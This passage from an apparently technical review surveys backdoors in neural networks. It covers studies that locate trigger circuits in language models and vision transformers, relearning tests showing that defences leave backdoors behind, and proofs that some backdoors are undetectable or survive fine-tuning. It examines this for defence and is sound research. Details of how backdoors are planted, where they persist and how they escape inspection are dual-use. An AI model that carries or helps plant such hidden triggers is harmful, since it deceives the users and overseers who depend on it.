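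The success of weight symmetry does not show whether a backdoor occupies a few channels or many, because training a whole network can overwrite ten important channels as easily as a thousand. Evidence about the backdoor's location has to come from small changes that leave the other weights alone, such as Li and colleagues' pruning of a BadNets classifier.

Weight symmetry could still help to study the question, because its realignment step matches channels in the purified encoder to those in the original. A researcher with the trigger could measure trigger-activated change in each matched pair and see whether purification had reduced it in a few channels or many. Distillation into a fresh student doesn't allow this comparison, because the student's channels needn't correspond to the teacher's.

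## Where backdoors sit in language models

A researcher who has the trigger can test where a backdoor is by changing one part of the network at a time and checking whether the backdoor still works. Pruning papers on image classifiers seldom do this, but several groups have done it for language models and one has for vision transformers.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Most are transformers. Each layer has an attention module, whose heads copy information between token positions, and an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. Both add their outputs to the residual stream, which holds a list of numbers for each position and serves as input to later layers.

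### Replacing whole modules

In an early study, *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium (24 layers, 355 million parameters) on data in which 3% of the samples had a three-word trigger before a toxic sentence. They measured the backdoor by the average probability of toxicity that a classifier assigned to the model's output, which was 0.29 with the trigger and 0.03 without it. To disable a module, they replaced its output with its average output on text without the trigger, so it could no longer react to the trigger.

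Replacing the MLP in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 lowered the score to between 0.13 and 0.19. Replacing most attention modules, or any module after layer 8, had little effect. Replacing the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 together, about 5% of the model's weights, lowered the score to 0.12 and raised the validation loss from 3.25 to 3.34. Replacing the layer 3 MLP alone gave 0.13, so the rest of the backdoor must have run through other parts of the model. Lamparth and Reuel didn't replace random pairs of modules, but the weak effect of replacing most other modules is a partial control.

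They also replaced the two MLPs with a much simpler linear map that responds to only two directions in the residual stream. Depending on how they scaled these directions, the score rose to 0.19 or fell to 0.07. This was an early sign that a few directions can carry part of a backdoor.

A module can affect how a model learns a backdoor without being important to the backdoor afterwards. In another experiment, Lamparth and Reuel froze one MLP's weights while the model learned the backdoor. Freezing the MLP in layer 13, 16 or 22 weakened the backdoor about as much as freezing the one in layer 2, with scores of 0.12 to 0.14, although replacing modules that late in the finished model had little effect.

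### Zeroing heads and subtracting their signal

In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked at attention heads in Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They fine-tuned three backdoors into each model. One makes the model mislabel news stories, one makes it refuse every request with the same sentence, and one makes it comply with harmful requests.

To rank the heads, they averaged each head's output on triggered prompts and pasted this average into the model while it processed a clean prompt. A head ranked high if this made the attacker's output much more likely. They then took the top 32 heads, about 3% of the total, and tried two interventions on triggered prompts. One set the heads' outputs to zero. The other added the heads' average outputs together into one vector and subtracted it from the residual stream at a single position in a single layer. These are the attack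 success rates, in per cent:

| Model | Backdoor | No change | Heads zeroed | Vector subtracted | Random vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Wrong label | 100.0 | 9.7 | 1.6 | 92.3 |
| Llama | Fixed refusal | 100.0 | 69.5 | 4.7 | 89.8 |
| Llama | Harmful compliance | 75.8 | 3.5 | 0.4 | 71.4 |
| Qwen | Wrong label | 91.9 | 30.7 | 0.0 | 89.7 |
| Qwen | Fixed refusal | 100.0 | 90.6 | 25.0 | 93.4 |
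| Qwen | Harmful compliance | 78.9 | 54.3 | 55.9 | 73.1 |

Removing about 3% of the heads lowers the attack success rate by over 90% in only two of the six cases, although the abstract presents this as the general result. Vectors built from 32 randomly chosen heads are a good control for the subtraction, but Yu and colleagues didn't zero random heads as a control for the removal. They also don't report how well the models handle ordinary prompts after either change.

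Subtracting the vector worked better than zeroing the heads in five of the six cases, probably because zeroing removes only what those 32 heads contribute, while subtraction can also cancel the same signal from other heads or MLPs. Yu and colleagues picked the best layer for each subtraction too, which helps its results.

The scoring is another weakness. A LessWrong post, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, reproduces these interventions and points out that the test for the fixed refusal looks for one exact sentence, so a model that refuses in slightly different words counts as cured. The test for harmful compliance overcounts attacks, because it treats any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. If an intervention made the model produce gibberish, the model would count as cured on the first test and as still backdoored on the second.

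Some of the same researchers later got a much cleaner result with a learned mask. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gave each unit, such as a head or a neuron, a mask value of 0 or 1 in two 8-billion-parameter models. The mask resembles the recovery mask in the image methods, but it is trained with the trigger, so that the masked model responds to triggered prompts as it would without the trigger. Switching off 0.42% of the units lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 0.4% and kept over 99% of general performance. The method searches for a small set that works, so it can't show that this set is the only one, and in Li and colleagues' image classifier, masking any one of four blocks was enough.

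### Following a trigger through the layers

The backdoors above come from fine-tuning, but the Gaperon models, a French-English family, learned theirs during pre-training. One three-word Latin phrase makes them continue an English text in French, and another makes them continue it in German.

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied versions of a backdoored model with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They gave the model a fake Latin phrase, replaced one attention head's output with its average output for the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the foreign text became. They also identified the heads that carry the output language when there is no trigger. Of the ten strongest heads on each list, three to six were on both, while almost none would be expected by chance. So the trigger partly works through heads that the models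 already use to choose a language.

Lasnier and colleagues then removed the shared heads and, for comparison, the same number of random heads. Removing the shared heads made the models worse at predicting German text than removing random ones did. For French, the two larger models showed no clear difference. Lasnier and colleagues think these models have other ways of producing French because they have seen far more of it than German.

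Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. They replaced the trigger with noise, restored one component's original output at a time, and measured how much of the preference for French returned. In layers 3 to 6, attention heads gather the trigger's nine tokens into the last position. No head there restored more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together restored 20% to 25%. The MLP in the last layer, which turns the signal into French words, restored 62%. When they scrambled the trigger's tokens as a control, the early heads had almost no effect. This controls for the words in the trigger but not for the choice of heads.

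In much of the second half of the network, simple classifiers trained to tell French from English labeled the triggered text as English. Yet corrupting the last position at any layer stopped the switch to French, so the signal was still present in a form the classifiers did not detect. The backdoor therefore passes through the last position, but the model also needs that position to predict any next word, so corrupting it harms the model's ordinary abilities.

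In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), by contrast, disabling single heads in the most important layers lowered the attack success rate by 38.2% to 60.2%. Both the backdoors and the test were different. Restoring a head can have a small effect even when removing it would have a large one. For example, if a backdoor needs ten heads to work together, removing one can stop it, but restoring one to a corrupted network may do almost nothing.

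### Neurons and directions

These studies use heads, MLPs and vectors as their units, and a backdoor can look compact in one unit and spread out in another. Suppose two neurons carry both an ordinary feature of strength $c$ and a trigger signal of strength $t$:

$$h=(t+c,\; t-c)$$

The next layer computes the trigger signal as the average of the two outputs and the ordinary feature as half their difference. For a clean picture with $c=2$, the outputs are $(2,-2)$. If the trigger adds a signal of $t=3$, they become $(5,1)$. Both neurons change by 3, so they tie when ranked by trigger-activated change. Pruning either neuron halves the trigger signal, but it also halves the ordinary feature and mixes the two. Pruning both neurons removes the ordinary feature along with the trigger signal.

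The trigger signal nevertheless has a single direction, $r=(1,1)/\sqrt2$, and a researcher can remove just that:

$$h'=h-(r\cdot h)\,r$$

This turns $(5,1)$ back into $(2,-2)$ and leaves the clean outputs unchanged. The same can happen with hundreds of neurons that each change only slightly. A backdoor can therefore be compact even if there is no small set of channels to prune.

Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, tested this on 33 image classifiers with the standard ViT-B/16 design. They took the average difference between the network's activations on triggered and clean versions of the same pictures, and used it as the backdoor direction. They then removed that direction from every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream:

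$$W_{\text{new}}=W-rr^{T}W$$

This removes one of the 768 dimensions in the network's residual stream, or about 0.13%. The average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 82.8% to 82.0%. Attack success dropped below 5% for every attack except Blended on CIFAR-100. In a separate test, adding the average difference to clean images at all positions of one layer made the network assign 93.7% of them to the attacker's class.

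Removing $r$ lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10, 0.6 on CIFAR-100 and 0.3 on Tiny ImageNet. If $r$ were simply the direction for the attacker's class, removing it would stop the network from predicting that class at all, and the attack success rate would fall for that reason. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 would then fall by almost 10 points, so the direction must be mostly separate from the class. Losing one class would lower accuracy by at most 1 point on CIFAR-100 and half a point on Tiny ImageNet, so those results can't rule out that the networks lost the class. The main results also don't compare $r$ with a random direction, although removing one random direction out of 768 would probably do little.

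### Responding to the trigger without controlling the backdoor

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to investigate which directions in the 1- and 8-billion-parameter Gaperon models respond to the trigger, and whether removing them stops the language switch. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set, often 32,768 in this study.

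The places where the trigger could be detected were often not the places where removing directions suppressed the backdoor. In layer 15 of the larger model, one direction in the attention output perfectly separated triggered prompts from other text, but removing the selected directions there didn't reduce the amount of French. Removing selected directions from the residual stream in the same layer lowered the share of French continuations from 82% to 3% and, in another run, the share of German continuations from 92% to 0%. These are the best results from a search over many settings. They cover only triggered prompts, so they don't show how the removal affects ordinary text. The attention directions are a useful comparison but not a random control.

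Lin and colleagues found that trigger-activated change agrees with neuron weight change. Because trigger-activated change measures only the response to the trigger, this agreement supports their method less strongly than a pruning test would.

### What carries over to image encoders

Attention heads and token positions have no counterpart in a ResNet, so the details of the language-model circuits don't apply to it. The vision-transformer result is more relevant, but those networks learned their backdoors from poisoned labels, unlike the encoders that BadEncoder or CTRL attack.

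Individual channels also have more meaning in a ResNet than in a transformer's residual stream. ReLU acts on each channel separately, so it would turn the clean outputs $(2,-2)$ in the example into $(2,0)$ and lose part of the ordinary feature. This gives some advantage to features that align with channels, though ReLU doesn't require that alignment. Pruning channels therefore makes more sense in a ResNet than in a vision transformer, where T-Core's filter treats each row of a weight matrix as a channel.

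Removing a direction is harder with BadEncoder, because triggered pictures have nearly identical final features, which hold little information about what each picture shows. Removing the direction from these features might stop the network from choosing the attacker's class, but it couldn't restore the correct one. The defender would have to remove the direction in an earlier layer, before the features become alike.

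The main obstacle is that a defender doesn't have the trigger. Antoun and colleagues came closest to this situation by training some autoencoders on text without the trigger. These autoencoders still contained directions that made the model write French or German over 90% of the time, but in those runs the autoencoder broke the backdoor, leaving nothing to remove. In layer 26, where the backdoor survived, removing directions cut French output from 75% to 39% and German from 92% to 39%. However, the researchers still used prompts containing the trigger to choose those directions.

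However, an approximate trigger may be enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger also set off backdoors in Llama-2-7B-chat. The French trigger in Gaperon worked at least 96% of the time in five of the six possible word orders. For images, a defender could reconstruct a substitute trigger, as InverTune does for CLIP, and use it to estimate the backdoor direction. Karayalçin and colleagues expect that a practical version of their method would need to reconstruct the trigger first.

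## Backdoors that survive pruning and backdoors that cannot be found

Most tests of a defence measure only whether the trigger still works. But a backdoor can return in a network that passes, so a low attack success rate doesn't show that the defender removed everything the backdoor needs. Several groups have measured what defences leave behind, and others have proved that some backdoors would escape every practical inspection, even with access to all the weights.

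### Measuring what a defence leaves behind

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024; not the group behind ULRL) judged purified classifiers by how fast they relearned the backdoor. They trained each network briefly on a small set of pictures, some with the trigger, and measured the attack success rate again. Clean networks hardly learned the backdoor from so few examples, so a purified network that learned it quickly had probably kept part of it.

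All five defences that Min and colleagues tested left part of the backdoor in place. After Adversarial Neuron Pruning, relearning brought the attack success rate back to about 82% on average. For comparison, they fine-tuned some networks on pictures containing the real trigger, with correct labels. This "exact purification" left an average rate of 1.34% on ResNet-18 classifiers for CIFAR-10, which rose only to 2.22% after relearning. Thorough removal is therefore possible, at least for someone who has the trigger.

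They also mixed the weights of the backdoored network, $W_0$, with those of the purified one, $W_1$:

$$W_t=(1-t)\,W_0+t\,W_1$$

With ordinary defences, the attack success rate passed 20% once the backdoored network made up more than half of the mix. With exact purification, it stayed at 2% or below until that share reached about 80%. Min and colleagues conclude that ordinary defences produce a network that is still too close to the backdoored one. This measure is less informative about pruning without fine-tuning, because mixing partly restores the pruned channels and so makes some recovery of the backdoor unavoidable.

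The proposed repair, Path-Aware Minimization, pushes the purified network further from the backdoored one. The defender reconstructs an approximate trigger and adds it to clean pictures, which keep their correct labels. At each training step, the defender computes the gradient at weights slightly closer to those of the backdoored network, then applies it to the current weights. The backdoor is stronger at those closer weights, so training continues to counter it even after the current network has stopped responding to the trigger.

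On the same classifiers, this left an attack success rate of 2.24%, which rose to 4.55% after relearning, and lowered clean accuracy from 94.57% to 92.68%. Min and colleagues write that the average attack success rate after relearning was below 4.5% on all three of their datasets, but their results give 7.48% for Tiny ImageNet, where the method also lowered clean accuracy by about 5 points.

### A harder set of attacks

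The repair did worse in later tests. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, used ten attacks, including several whose trigger features overlap with those of ordinary pictures. They also proposed a method of their own, BI-BAU, which trains the network on altered pictures that imitate the backdoor's effect but keep the original content. These are the averages for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

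| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.32% | 97.00% | – |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 86.34% | 17.07% | 51.35% |
| Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | 84.59% | 27.22% | 52.98% |
| Path-Aware Minimization | 83.14% | 12.86% | 45.18% |
| BI-BAU, target class unknown | 84.18% | 3.91% | 12.48% |
| Fine-tuning with the real trigger | 87.35% | 0.44% | 10.04% |

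The averages combine two kinds of failure. Reconstructive Neuron Pruning had already failed against three of the ten attacks, with attack success rates above 70% before any relearning. Over the other seven, relearning raised the average from 3.9% to 37.7%. For BadNets the rate rose only from 0.66% to 1.66%, which fits the earlier evidence that pruning a few dozen channels can disable that backdoor. For ISSBA, the attack called SSBA in earlier tests, it rose from 0.40% to 92.50%, even though it had been lower than the BadNets rate before relearning.

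Relearning speed doesn't depend only on how much of the backdoor remains, however. Refool, an attack that disguises its trigger as a reflection, came back to 70.80% after fine-tuning with the real trigger, but only to 26.98% after Reconstructive Neuron Pruning. Pruning without the trigger seems unlikely to have removed more of the backdoor than fine-tuning with it. Some triggers may be easy to learn from a few examples, and a heavily pruned network may be slower to learn anything.

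*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) defines a different measure, the Backdoor Existence Coefficient, which is high if a defended network's layers still respond to the trigger much as the backdoored network's did. The paper reports that the coefficient stayed high after various defences, even when the attack success rate was low.

The two measures can give conflicting results. Zhu and colleagues rescaled the coefficient to run from 0 to 1. For BadNets, Adversarial Neuron Pruning left a high coefficient, 0.62, but an attack success rate of only 3.60% after relearning. SAU, a defence that trains on adversarial pictures, left a low coefficient, 0.17, but a success rate of 96.90%. The pruned network may still have detected the trigger but lost the channels that turned that detection into a prediction of the attacker's class. The language-model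 experiments described earlier showed a similar gap between responding to a trigger and acting on it.

There is some evidence that removing directions leaves less of the backdoor behind than pruning does. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) compares its method, OrthoPurify, with Fine-Pruning and Lipschitz pruning on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures. The pruned models relearned the backdoor quickly, while the attack success rate rose much more slowly after OrthoPurify. We would expect this if the backdoor occupied directions shared by many channels.

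BI-BAU came closest to fine-tuning with the real trigger, but it too works less well when the backdoor and the ordinary task overlap. Against two attacks designed to increase this overlap, it kept the attack success rate below 10% even after relearning, but clean accuracy fell from about 92% to 75%. Contrastive attacks such as CTRL may cause the same problem in encoders. None of these tests covers T-Core's filter, whose retraining might leave less of the backdoor behind than pruning does.

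A filter that inspects an encoder before fine-tuning can also miss a backdoor that appears only afterwards. Li, Wang and colleagues report such backdoors in *Dormant Backdoor*, with attack success rates below 1% before fine-tuning and above 99% after it. T-Core may limit this risk because it keeps the trusted channels fixed while it trains the rest, but a user who later fine-tunes the whole encoder would be relying on an inspection of the old weights.

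### What nobody can detect

All of this evidence comes from attacks that researchers already knew how to test for. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether a dishonest trainer could plant a backdoor that no test would reveal. In their definition, the trainer holds a secret key and can use it to change the classifier's answer on any input by altering that input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem.

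Their results depend on what the user can see:

| What the user sees | Classifiers covered | Unproven assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Any | One-way functions exist |
| Weights and training data | One hidden layer of random cosine features | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Weights and training data | One hidden layer of random ReLU features | Sparse PCA is hard |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. The lattice problems involve finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids, and some encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on their difficulty. Sparse PCA means finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many noisy variables.

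The result for outputs covers any classifier, but someone who reads the weights might still see something suspicious. Even then, no efficient algorithm without the key could find an input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ. A defence that has to reconstruct a working trigger would therefore fail, even if the defender knew there was a backdoor.

The results for visible weights are stronger but cover far simpler networks. If a ranking of channels reliably differed between clean and backdoored versions of these networks, it could be used to solve the underlying hard problem efficiently. But the first layer's weights in these networks are random and never trained, unlike those of a ResNet-18. Their known distribution makes it possible to define exactly what a clean network should look like.

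Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that fine-tuning can't remove every backdoor. For any network, there is another of similar size that gives the same outputs and that gradient descent leaves unchanged. They left open whether the backdoors hidden from someone who sees the weights can also survive fine-tuning.

### Extensions to deeper networks

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the result for visible weights to deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input. The later layers must not greatly magnify or shrink the difference between two inputs. The inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range, as pixel values are.

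Even a detector with unlimited computing power can't reliably find the backdoor in such networks. If the first layer reduces $n$ input numbers to $m$, the detector's advantage over guessing is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. With a hundredfold compression, this limit is about 0.1.

A ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 doesn't meet these conditions. Its first layer expands the picture from 3,072 input numbers to 65,536 outputs, and its weights are trained. ReLU also breaks the second condition, because it turns all negative values into zero. The backdoor is also a different kind. It lets its owner find very different inputs with nearly identical outputs, which no one else can do efficiently, but it doesn't send every triggered picture to a chosen class.

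Bogdanov and colleagues point out a weakness in the 2022 result for cosine networks. Anyone can efficiently find inputs that fool such a network at least as well as the backdoor does, so the backdoor's owner gains little from it even if it is undetectable.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) applies the sparse PCA approach to pre-trained classifiers with several layers, which are closer to the networks people download. An undetectability result for these classifiers has to specify which clean networks the backdoored one resembles, because trained weights don't follow a known random distribution. Earlier work covered arbitrary networks and language models, but it used indistinguishability obfuscation, a still impractical way of hiding how a program works.

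### Removal without detection

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes invisible germs. They define security without reference to triggers. The defender first chooses a "canonical" distribution of clean models, such as those honest training would produce. The defence is secure if its output is essentially the same as a model from that distribution, whatever model the attacker supplied.

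This requires the supplied model to be accurate on average and the true labels to follow a suitable pattern. The defender can check the first condition with a modest number of labelled samples, but usually has to assume the second. The attacker can't influence the second condition because it is a fact about the world rather than the model.

One defense applies when the correct answer is close to a linear function of the input. To get a safe answer for an input $x^*$, the defender picks two random points on a line through it, runs the model on them, and extrapolates. Suppose the model outputs 5 at a distance of 2 from $x^*$ and 7 at a distance of 3 in the same direction. The output rises by 2 per unit of distance, so the answer at $x^*$ should be 1. A backdoor that makes the model output 100 at $x^*$ has no effect, because the defender never runs the model on $x^*$ itself.

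The attacker may also have corrupted a few other points, so the defender repeats the procedure and takes the median. Each point queried must follow the same distribution as ordinary inputs, or the attacker could corrupt the points the defender is likely to query. The method needs no labelled data beyond the accuracy check, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input variables, $n$. However, the basic version can magnify the model's ordinary errors by a factor proportional to $n$.

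A second method produces a whole clean model. It works when each input is a list of yes-or-no values drawn uniformly at random and the true labels depend mainly on a few strong patterns, as in a shallow decision tree. An accurate model has to contain those patterns even if it has a backdoor, so the defender uses the supplied model to find them, then measures their strengths again on fresh data.

Both methods use only the model's outputs, so they cannot show where in the model a backdoor is. They also don't apply directly to photographs, because whether a picture shows a truck is not close to a linear function of its pixels. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the results as preliminary evidence that the idea could work in practice.

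A simpler defence in the 2022 paper averages the classifier's answers over noisy copies of the input. Small changes to the input then can't change the average much, but the defender has to know how large a change the trigger makes. According to the 2024 paper, an attacker can also corrupt the answers for all inputs near a chosen one, which makes the average wrong too.

### Detecting a trigger when it arrives

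Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task, which is to judge a single input. They define it as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function $f$ from an agreed class.
2. Chance picks an input $x^*$ from that distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ at $x^*$ but on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
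4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, and has to tell which.

The trigger has to be chosen at random. If attackers could choose it, they could start with a function that already had a backdoor and remove that backdoor, and the defender could not tell the original from the altered version.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

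$$\max\!\left(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

Here $d$ is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. $\Theta$ means the expression holds up to a constant factor. The defence relearns the function from random examples labelled by the suspect model, predicts the label of the given input, and compares its prediction with the model's answer. It repeats this with new examples and takes a majority vote.

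Suppose the backdoor affects one in a million inputs ($\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$) and the VC dimension $d$ is 1,000. The proof uses about $1/(5\varepsilon)$, or 200,000, examples per round, so each round has at most about a one-in-five chance of including an affected input. With enough rounds, the defender wins at least about 98.5% of the time. But a network with millions of weights can have a VC dimension in the millions, and then the guarantee holds only if the backdoor affects a far smaller share of inputs.

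If an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions, an efficient defence for that class also exists. The class of all polynomial-size circuits has no efficient defence, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. For polynomial-size decision trees and uniformly random inputs, defence is much faster than learning. The defender inspects how the model reaches its answer by following the input through the tree, and rejects the input if the path is unusually long. This works because a backdoor that affects very few inputs has to be deep in the tree.

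### How both kinds of result can hold

A defence can succeed against both attacks in the experiments, BadNets and BadEncoder, without contradicting the impossibility results, which concern the best possible attack on particular classes of networks. Neither attack was designed to be indistinguishable from honest training in the cryptographic sense, and BadEncoder's effect on the features is easy to measure given the trigger.

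*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives another reason why known attacks may be easier to deal with. If an attacker plants a backdoor only through the labels of poisoned data, the training algorithm must learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples of that rule could learn it by running the same algorithm. An attacker therefore cannot use poisoned labels to plant a rule that no defender could learn this way.

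In experiments on four language models, Kaneko tried two kinds of rule based on a secret key. With the easy rule, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together, while with the hard rule, both stayed at chance. This argument doesn't cover the undetectable backdoors of 2022, because there the attacker tampers with the randomness used in training. It also doesn't cover contrastive poisoning without labels, and it assumes the defender has examples of the trigger, which users of pruning methods don't have.

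T-Core's filter could in principle destroy even an undetectable backdoor, because it resets a tenth of each layer whether or not the encoder has one. But the defender couldn't use the mask to check whether there was a backdoor. Unlearning and recovery are efficient algorithms, so in the networks that the theorems cover, the mask values would look the same with and without one.

Success against known attacks therefore doesn't refute the impossibility results. Stopping twelve known attacks is not evidence that a defence would stop one designed so that no efficient method can detect it. Showing that would require a proof about the defence, and the proofs so far cover either simple kinds of data or triggers of limited size.
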